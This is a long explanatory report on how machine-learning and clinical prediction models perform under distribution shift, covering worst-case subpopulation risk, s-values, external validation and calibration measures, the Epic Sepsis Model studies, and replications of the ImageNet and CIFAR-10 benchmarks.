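Suppose ten equally large groups of patients have average losses of 0.30, 0.22, 0.18, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. The overall loss is 0.103. If nothing is held fixed, the worst 30% subpopulation consists of the first three groups, and its loss is (0.30 + 0.22 + 0.18)/3 = 0.233. The loss in another population also cannot exceed 0.233 if only the sizes of the groups change and no group becomes more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as common.

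Suppose the first five groups are older patients, the last five are younger, and the age distribution is immutable. The subpopulation must then contain 30% of each age band, which is one and a half groups from each. The worst such subpopulation contains all of the 0.30 group, half of the 0.22 group, all of the 0.06 group and half of the 0.05 group. Its loss is (0.30 + 0.11 + 0.06 + 0.025)/3 = 0.165. Holding the age distribution fixed removes more than half of the increase in loss.

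Real data rarely come in ten distinct groups. Selecting the individual patients with the highest losses doesn't solve this, because if a model is wrong about 10% of patients, the worst tenth will always have an error rate of 100%. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore split the test data into parts. For each part, they use the other parts to learn which values of W and Z go with high losses, and where to set the cut-off for each Z. They then select the patients whose predicted loss is above the cut-off and use those patients' actual losses to correct the estimate.

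Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers trained it on emergency department records from Hospital A, where 2.1% of 278,947 visits involved sepsis, and the evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors at Hospital A ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients, while those at Hospital B, in the same network, ordered it for 23%. Subbaswamy and colleagues held demographics and disease status fixed, let test orders vary, and looked for the group of Hospital A's patients on which the model would do worst. The worst 39% had an ordering rate of 23%, the same as Hospital B's, so they used the model's accuracy on this group to predict its accuracy at Hospital B. The actual accuracy there was about the same as predicted, and only slightly lower than at Hospital A.

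This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one pair of hospitals with similar patients, and the researchers used Hospital B's ordering rate to choose which subpopulation to examine. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 97.9% of the time. The analysis was more useful for describing where the model might do worse. In the worst subpopulations, test orders were less closely related to sepsis, which suggests that the model would do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Developers could include that warning with the product.

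### The smallest change that does the damage

Developers can also fix the damage first and calculate how little has to change to cause it. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, do this for two kinds of change at once. A case can count for more or less than before, as when a group becomes more common, and its inputs can move, as when a clerk mistypes a value. If case i has inputs xᵢ and outcome yᵢ, the method looks for new inputs xᵢ′ and weights wᵢ that minimise

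(1/n) Σ [θ₁ wᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² + θ₂ φ(wᵢ)],

while the weights average 1 and the weighted loss reaches a chosen level r. The first term is the cost of moving inputs, measured by squared distance. The second is the cost of reweighting, and one choice for it is φ(w) = w log w − w + 1, which is zero when a weight stays at 1. The user sets θ₁ and θ₂. An infinite θ₁ forbids corrupted inputs and an infinite θ₂ forbids reweighting. The higher the minimum cost, the more stable the model.

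There is a good reason to include both. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and r is an error rate of 20%. With reweighting alone, the cheapest way to get there is to double the weight of every wrong case and multiply the others by 0.89. With θ₂ = 1, the cost is

0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) = 0.044.

The calculation uses only the model's error rate, so every model with a 10% error rate looks equally stable. Shifting the inputs distinguishes between these models, because a case already close to the decision boundary needs only a small shift to cross it.

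Blanchet and colleagues trained a small neural network on 2,000 Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Changing one input at a time, along with the weights, they calculated the smallest change that would raise the error rate to 40%. An indicator for "American Indian" was among the inputs that needed the least change. This led them to compare accuracy by race, which they could have done without the sensitivity analysis, and they found 72% accuracy in the worst-served racial group, against 82% overall.

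The damage levels in these experiments are extreme. In another test on the same task, r was a logarithmic loss of 3.0, equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of about 5%. Always giving it a probability of 50% would produce a loss of only 0.69. The model that needs the largest change to become that bad is not necessarily the one that needs the largest change to become slightly worse, so developers should set r to the highest loss they would tolerate.

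### The smallest shift that reverses a conclusion

Often the claim is a comparison, such as "the new model has a lower loss than the old one", and the important question is whether a shift could reverse it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the stability of the sign of any such quantity. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), which is the average of log(P/P₀) under P and is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a quantity θ and a source distribution P₀,

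s = max of exp(−KL(P‖P₀)) over all distributions P with θ(P) = 0.

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the sign of θ, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting of the source population could. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning. If θ is the mean μ of a normally distributed variable with standard deviation σ, then s = exp(−μ²/(2σ²)).

Collecting more data makes a p-value smaller but does not change the s-value. Under the formula, the 0.6 threshold is strict, because it flags every mean smaller than about one standard deviation. If a new model reduces the loss by 0.02 on average, and the reduction varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.3, the s-value is 0.998. Most comparisons between good models would look very unstable by this measure.

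Gupta and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that the general s-value can be very conservative, since not everything about a population changes at once. They propose a directional s-value, which lets the distribution of one variable shift while the distribution of everything else, given that variable, stays the same. Suppose half the patients are young, and the new model reduces the loss by 0.05 in young patients but raises it by 0.01 in old ones. The average reduction is again 0.02. It falls to zero when only one patient in six is young, which gives a directional s-value of 0.785 for age. If the new model were better in both age groups, no change in the age distribution could reverse the comparison, and the value would be 0.

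The s-value considers reweightings of the data but not changes to the values themselves. Anscombe's quartet, from 1973, consists of four small datasets with the same fitted slope and p-value. In the fourth, every point but one has the same x, so the slope depends entirely on that one point. The s-value for this dataset is still 0 because no reweighting can make the slope negative, although a typing error in that point could. Blanchet and colleagues cover this kind of change by letting input values vary.

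Gupta and Rothenhäusler ran a test on real data from a 1970s American job-training experiment with 722 participants. The programme raised yearly earnings by an estimated $820, but shifts in participants' age, education or previous earnings could reverse the sign. In two parts of the data with different kinds of participants, the estimates were +$1,637 and −$848, more than two and a half standard errors apart. When the researchers reweighted one part to match the other's averages on those three variables, its estimate moved closer to the other's. They appear to have chosen the variables using both parts, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real transfer.

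### Shifts that the data do not contain

Reweighting by recorded variables cannot show the effect of unrecorded ones. The sepsis analysis describes a change in hospital policy only if Z includes everything that influences both the test orders and the outcome. If doctors order the test for patients who look grey and nobody records this, the analysis's forecast can be wrong. Reweighting also misses the effect of a change in treatment, as in the example of the asthma patients in the pneumonia data.

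One response is to assume a limit on the hidden change. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) assumes that the average outcome for people with the same inputs differs between source and target by at most Γ, and finds the Γ at which a conclusion would reverse. If a new model's loss is 0.02 lower, a hidden change of 0.02 in that difference is enough to overturn the conclusion that it is better. To decide which values of Γ are plausible, the paper relies on a 2025 finding by Jin and colleagues that concept shift is typically no larger than covariate shift, which developers can measure. That may be a reasonable guide for surveys, but it fails when a hospital changes its treatment policy and still admits the same patients.

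Reweighting also cannot produce cases that the data lack. Subbaswamy and colleagues concede this, noting that emergency department data cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care. Similarly, *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* says that validating a model by leaving out centres does not guarantee that it will work in types of care or populations absent from the dataset. In an experiment on wine ratings, Gupta and Rothenhäusler had to add some white wines to a training set of reds before they could reweight it towards whites. When they added only 1% of the whites, reweighting hardly improved one of the two estimates they examined.

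Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, create new cases instead. They look for the smallest change to the data that gives one input a chosen average. That change adds the same amount to everyone's value, so raising the mean age from 38 to 45 makes each person seven years older. Nobody knows the true outcomes of these invented people, so Monteiro and Loubes cannot compute accuracy, as they acknowledge. They track the share of positive predictions, which shows how strongly a model responds to age but not whether it responds correctly. The method leaves the other inputs unchanged, so an 18-year-old student becomes a 25-year-old student with the same education and job.

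*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies shifts in directions that never occurred in training. The data do not determine the usual worst-case risk for these shifts, so the paper replaces it with the worst value consistent with the data, which it can calculate only for linear models.

### Using a worst case to decide

A worst case can be too pessimistic to guide a decision, since almost any model fails on a sufficiently strange population. Subbaswamy and colleagues address this by letting users hold variables fixed, and Gupta and Rothenhäusler by restricting the shift to one variable. Both approaches require knowing which variables will shift. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) acknowledges that such knowledge is unrealistic, but still defends worst-case designs because they protect against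 threats that the researcher has specified in advance.

*Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) treats a shift as the sum of many small random changes rather than assuming the worst case. The shift then acts like extra sampling error, and researchers can widen their confidence intervals to allow for it. This assumption fitted several datasets, but American health survey data showed a pattern that random changes alone did not explain. The assumption also poorly describes a single large change, such as a hospital replacing its laboratory system.

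Worst-case estimates can also be too optimistic if the groups are too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested image classifiers by their accuracy in the worst group. One training method did well, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the mix of cases within the minority group changed. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that their estimate becomes noisy as the subpopulation gets smaller, and that it may understate the risk by smoothing over rare cases with high losses.

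A workable compromise is to calculate the worst-case risk for a series of shares and find where it exceeds the tolerance. For the ten groups above, with nothing held fixed and a tolerance of 0.15, the loss is 0.137 for the worst 70% and 0.152 for the worst 60%. The model could therefore exceed the tolerance once the hardest groups are about 1.7 times as common as in the source. People who know the target hospital can judge whether that is likely. If one of those groups is patients over 80, they can check whether the hospital's share of such patients is closer to 10% or 17%.

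## Validating the model on new populations

The tests described so far reuse the developers' existing data. In an external validation study, researchers apply the finished model to people whose data were not used to develop it and compare its predictions with what happened to them. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) divides such a study into five steps: finding a suitable dataset, making the predictions, measuring performance, assessing clinical usefulness and reporting the findings. Finding the dataset needs the most thought, because no later analysis can make up for the wrong patients or a badly recorded outcome.

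### Freezing the model and choosing the population

Before the test, researchers freeze the model's formula or software file, its rules for filling in missing values and any threshold for action. If they refit the formula to the new hospital's patients, they have built a new model, and the test no longer measures how well the original works there.

They also choose how the new patients should differ from the original ones. Clinical researchers distinguish three designs.

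| Design | New data | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Later patients at the original hospital | Whether the model still works there | Performance anywhere else |
| Geographic | Patients at another hospital or in another country | Whether the model works at that place | Performance at a third place |
| Domain | Another kind of patient or care, such as children instead of adults | Whether the model works for that kind | Performance in any other domain |

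Binuya and colleagues report that methodologists consider temporal validation a weak test and domain validation the strongest, because a new domain differs most from the original. But the right test depends on the intended use. De Hond and colleagues recommend temporal validation for the doctors and managers of a hospital that wants to keep using its own model. Geographic validation is for doctors at a new site, and for manufacturers, insurers and regulators who want evidence that a model works widely.

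A test in a new place often uses newer data as well, so a drop in performance could come from either change. One way to separate them is to test across both time and place. Saelmans, Reps and colleagues (2026) did this in *Temporal External Validation and External Validation*, using health-care databases from several countries to test all four generations of QRISK, a British model that predicts a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease. This design lets researchers assess whether each update kept pace with a changing population and, separately, how well a British model works abroad.

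### Checking that the data mean the same thing

Databases for a new population often lack one of the model's inputs. QRISK, for example, uses the Townsend score, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation calculated from the British census. Databases in other countries don't contain it, so researchers must substitute another measure or give everyone the same value, which means they test a modified version of QRISK.

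Inputs with the same name can also be recorded differently. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined women with ovarian tumours. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% between clinicians, partly because they disagreed about what counted. Even more precise measurements can cause problems. If a model's formula was fitted to hurried blood-pressure readings, the model may do worse with precise ones.

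The definition of the outcome can matter even more. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits using three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which most researchers use, and 0.85 under the definition for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. In a study that changed both the hospital and the definition, the AUC could therefore drop by 0.09 because of the definition alone.

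### Measuring how different the new patients are

Before interpreting the result, researchers can use Debray and colleagues' method from the first section. They fit a logistic regression that predicts whether each patient comes from the new or the original sample, using the outcome and the first model's inputs. If the regression's AUC is close to 0.5, as it was for one of the thrombosis samples, poor performance by the first model in the new sample suggests overfitting or a mistake in processing the data. If the AUC is close to 1, good performance by the first model is evidence of transportability.

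Debray and colleagues also compare the average and the spread of the model's scores. A higher average means the new patients have higher predicted risks. A smaller spread means they are more alike, which lowers the AUC even if every predicted risk is correct. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, whose patients tend to be alike. The median AUC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in the trials, but 0.68 after an adjustment for the mix of patients, so about a third of the drop came from the mix.

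### Three measures of calibration

The observed/expected ratio (O/E) is the number of people who had the outcome divided by the sum of the predicted risks. If the predicted risks of 1,000 patients add up to 100 and 130 patients have the outcome, O/E is 1.3, so the model's predictions are too low on average.

The other two measures use log odds. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which in a logistic model such as the thrombosis one is simply the score. Researchers fit two equations to the new data:

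log odds of the outcome = a + score

log odds of the outcome = c + b × score

The constant a is the calibration-in-the-large. It is 0 if the predictions are right on average, positive if they are too low and negative if they are too high. The coefficient b is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1.

A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. If b is 0.5 and c is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. The usual cause is overfitting, which makes a model treat chance patterns as informative. The slope also falls below 1 if the predictors are more weakly related to the outcome in the new population.

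Two examples from Riley and colleagues show why a study needs more than one measure. A model for death within 30 days of a heart attack had a nearly perfect O/E of 1.01 in 38,642 new patients, but its slope was 0.72. A plot of observed against predicted risk showed the predictions were accurate up to about 15% and too high above 20%. A breast cancer model tested in Germany had the opposite problem. Its slope was 1.10, with a 95% interval that included 1, but its O/E was 1.27, so the cancer came back more often than the model predicted.

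Riley and colleagues recommend drawing a smooth calibration curve through all the patients' data. Many researchers instead plot one point for each of ten groups of patients. This can hide errors at the extremes, and changing the number of groups can make the same model look better.

### How many people to include

The required sample size depends on how precise the answer must be. If φ is the proportion of people who have the outcome and n the number of people in the study, the standard error of the logarithm of O/E is

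SE of ln(O/E) = √((1 − φ)/(nφ)).

Suppose 10% of patients have the outcome, and researchers want a 95% interval of ±0.1 on the log scale. If O/E is 1, that interval runs from 0.90 to 1.11. The standard error must be 0.1/1.96 = 0.051, so

n = (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²) = 0.9/(0.1 × 0.051²) ≈ 3,460 people, of whom 346 have the outcome.

The older rule of 100 cases and 100 non-cases is much less strict. At the same prevalence, it means 1,000 people, and the interval runs from 0.83 to 1.20. A predicted risk of 10% could then correspond to a real risk of 8% to 12%, which may be good enough for some decisions. The target of ±0.1 can also be needlessly strict. If only 1% of people have the outcome, it requires about 38,000 people to estimate the average risk to within a tenth of a percentage point.

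Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, object to any fixed rule for sample size, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They simulated studies of 100 covid-19 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, using a model designed to be perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the calibration curves gave observed risks anywhere from about 60% to 100%. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* lists the minimum sample sizes for a real study of that model, ISARIC 4C: 347 people for the AUC, 423 for O/E and 949 for the calibration slope. Researchers should use the largest, because a study of 347 people could estimate the AUC precisely but provide almost no useful information about the slope.

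All these sample size calculations require guesses about how the model will perform. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* proposes a method that treats those guesses as uncertain.

### Combining several sites

When researchers have results from several hospitals, they can combine them in a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that true performance varies between hospitals. It estimates the average and the standard deviation between hospitals, τ. For k hospitals, the approximate 95% prediction interval for the next one is

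average ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.

Suppose ten hospitals have an average ln(O/E) of 0, with SE = 0.08 and τ = 0.25. The confidence interval for the average O/E runs from 0.85 to 1.17. The prediction interval for an eleventh hospital (using t = 2.31) is much wider, from 0.55 to 1.83. As with the stroke data, more patients from the same hospitals would hardly narrow the prediction interval. The calculation assumes that the next hospital resembles the ones in the study, and τ is hard to estimate from only a few hospitals.

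Prediction intervals can be wide in practice. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from covid-19 that was tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89, so the number of deaths at a new hospital could be anywhere from about a quarter of what the model predicts to almost double. The AUC averaged 0.77, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.87.

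### Reporting and appraising a study

Two checklists cover how to report and appraise studies of prediction models. TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) lists 27 items that a paper should report, whether its model uses regression or machine learning. It replaced the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. PROBAST+AI (Moons et al., 2025) updates a 2019 tool for judging whether a study's results are biased and whether they apply to the reader's setting. Its part on validation studies has 18 questions about the participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis.

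The older PROBAST questions are also useful for choosing a dataset. They include whether every predictor is available when doctors would use the model, and whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictor values. A paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still describe a bad model, but nobody can tell whether a model is good without complete reporting.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

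The sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, calculates a score every 15 minutes to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. It is a logistic regression developed on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before independent researchers published a test of it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had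 to assess about eight to find one. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, reassessing patients at every alert would have required 109 assessments to find each case of sepsis in the next four hours.

Much of the gap between the AUCs probably comes from how each analysis defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores from after treatment began. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients.

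Epic's definition also counted it as a success when the model detected sepsis that doctors already suspected, since the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance on data from before patients received tests or treatment.

Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals do before using the model, and that the researchers' low threshold suited a rapid response team rather than a ward doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher one could not have reduced the number of missed cases. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying its customers could see the full formula.

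Epic made a better argument in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and Epic said it would probably have helped doctors find them. Wong, Otles and colleagues cited the same 183 patients as evidence of how little the model added. The model flagged 38 patients for each of the 183, and whether that is worthwhile is a question of net benefit that depends on the burden of an unnecessary assessment. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. This association could have other causes, but deaths are a more important outcome than the AUC.

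Other tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many decision trees. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. The table compares the published tests, counting each hospital stay or visit once.

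| Place and period | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

In the largest study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and ran both versions of the model on the same patients. At every site, the second version did better than the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may miss many more cases or get far too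 many alerts. At Michigan, the analysis also left out 30% of sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model can't give a reliable score that early.

Each of the four systems had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study is closer to a temporal validation of four local models than to a geographic validation of one. It is therefore evidence about Epic's training procedure. Doctors also saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis under Sepsis-3. The number of diagnoses didn't rise, so this effect was probably small.

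At Mass General Brigham and Tufts, the model ran silently, which avoids this problem. Both studies show how much the AUC depends on which comparisons it includes. Of the visits that Dutta and colleagues analysed, 68% were by emergency patients who went home, who are easy to tell from patients with sepsis. Among admitted emergency patients, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays. They got an AUC of 0.86 with the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score. When they instead checked every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. Wong, Currey and colleagues got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over 12 hours, but they used tuned models and averaged the results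 differently. For a nurse who has to respond to each alert, the hourly figures are more relevant than the AUC for the whole stay.

### A success and a failure from 2026

*AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested a model for delirium, a state of sudden confusion, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York at a second hospital in the same system. Without being retrained, the model had an AUC of 0.91 at the second hospital, compared with 0.94 at the original, even though the patients differed in age, diagnosis and rates of dementia. About 26% of the patients it flagged at the second hospital had delirium.

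After the second hospital started using the model, staff detected delirium in 19.6% of monthly admissions, up from 9.2%. This is promising, but the patients before and after the change differed in age, and the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. Two hospitals in one system may also share record-keeping habits that a third hospital would not have.

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study, published in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, in which researchers trained a model for risks in pregnancy on public Asian datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which many researchers would still consider good, but the expected calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed risks, rose from 0.045 to 0.234. The predicted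 risks would have badly misled a clinic that relied on them. Among the third of women with the highest blood sugar, the AUC was only 0.58, with a wide 95% interval (0.43 to 0.73) because the group was small.

### Whether a model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that researchers should never call a model "validated". Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so one good result only shows that a model worked in one place at one time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialised cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and every model had a higher AUC at the specialised centres. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk in a British and Irish study covering 2001 to 2011. Early in the study, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients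 died. By the end, the average prediction was 7.6% and 2.8% died, although the AUC did not decline steadily.

Taken literally, the argument would also apply to drugs and bridges, because no finite number of tests can guarantee the next result. It has force here because the measured differences are large, as the prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89 for the covid-19 model shows. If a model had performed almost identically at fifty varied hospitals, a fifty-first would have good reason to trust it, and Van Calster and colleagues agree that such a record would be reassuring. The practical disagreement is therefore small, and describing a model as "valid for" a named population, as Sperrin and colleagues suggest, is a good compromise.

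Van Calster and colleagues question journals that require an external validation in every paper on a new model, because developers can pick an outside dataset on which the model does well. They also reject pass marks such as an AUC above 0.7, which have no scientific basis. They would rather see fewer new models and more tests of promising ones at many sites. A model would then be validated locally before each hospital starts using it, and monitored and updated afterwards.

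Local validation is hard for small hospitals. A hospital that sees 50 cases a year would need about seven years to collect the 346 cases calculated above, and by then its patients and treatments may have changed. After two years it would have 100 cases, enough to detect an error as large as an O/E of 0.65. A small hospital can use pooled results from similar hospitals as a first estimate, run the model silently to look for large errors, and keep recording outcomes once doctors start to use the model.

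## What a benchmark score says about other data

People choosing a model often have no validation study, only a score on a public benchmark, which measures performance on images or questions that somebody else collected. To learn how well such scores predict performance on other data, researchers have rebuilt well-known test sets, retested thousands of models on shifted data, and retrained old designs on a deliberately different collection.

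### Rebuilding two famous test sets

By 2019, developers had been competing on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has photos in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

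For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew on the same larger collection of small images as the original dataset, and two of them labelled 2,000 images. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo website Flickr and took pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 photos and selected those that showed a given class, and at least ten workers judged each photo. The grids also contained original ImageNet photos, so the researchers could see how often workers selected those. They then chose 10,000 new photos with a similar selection rate.

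Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| ImageNet model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

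Chance cannot explain the drop, because an accuracy measured on 10,000 photos has a 95% interval of at most one point either way. Overfitting to the old test set is also unlikely to explain it. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had seen the most earlier results. Instead, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.1 additional points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could have inflated every score by the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

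They favor the explanation that the new images are slightly harder. To test it, they assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos, using only photos that workers had selected more often. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points on the main new test set, where the average selection rate was 73%. It fell by 3.2 points on the second set, where the rate was 85%, and rose by 2.1 points on the third, where the rate was 93%. Changing how many workers must agree on a photo therefore moved the average accuracy by 14 points, and few people would think to report that choice.

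The original photos had a selection rate of 71%, so by this measure the main new test set should have been no harder. But each photo's rate was only a rough estimate from about ten workers. If the Flickr pool contained many poor photos, some would have reached the required rate by luck, and the new set would be harder than its selection rate suggests. Part of the 11.8 points may therefore come from the replication itself.

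In the notation of the first section, the evidence suggests that R_P(f) − r is small, so the published scores were about right for the images the benchmark represents, which supports their internal validity. But R_Q(f) − R_P(f) is around 11 points for the best ImageNet model, even though the researchers made Q as close to P as they could. This is strong evidence against the external validity of the absolute score.

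Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports a similar pattern for text. A rebuilt test set for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, showed no sign that models had overfit to the original after more than five years of heavy use. Models of all kinds did much worse on three further test sets with passages from other sources, but their ranking was again mostly the same.

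### Accuracy on the line

The drops were so regular that one model's new score can be predicted from the scores of others. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary held-out data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after a change of scale:

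Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v.

The probit, Φ⁻¹, is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The probit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100% more than differences near 50%.

Two models with known scores on both test sets are enough to draw the line. AlexNet's accuracies of 56.5% and 44.0% become 0.164 and −0.151, and ResNet-152's 78.3% and 67.0% become 0.782 and 0.440. The slope u is therefore (0.440 + 0.151) / (0.782 − 0.164) = 0.96, and v is −0.31. PNASNet's 82.9% on the original test set becomes 0.950, so its predicted value on the new one is 0.60, which converts back to 72.6%. The observed accuracy was 72.2%.

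The change of scale matters more for a model whose accuracy is far from that of the other two. Fisher vectors, an older method, had an original accuracy of 35.1%. Their observed accuracy on the new photos was 24.1%. The probit line predicts 25%, while a line through the raw percentages predicts 21%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they warn against treating it as the true explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

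Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on each test set, so the probits on two test sets are linear functions of each other. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers the line. The crucial assumption is that images that are hard for one classifier are hard for all of them.

The table gives R² for some of the shifts Miller and colleagues studied. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for.

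| Original data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set of 2019 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photos, 2002–2013 | Photos from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Photos from wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Photos from wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

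Where the trend was tight, training longer, adding more data of the same kind or changing the settings moved models along the line but not off it. The line is also far more informative than Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which guarantees similar accuracy only when the two populations are similar.

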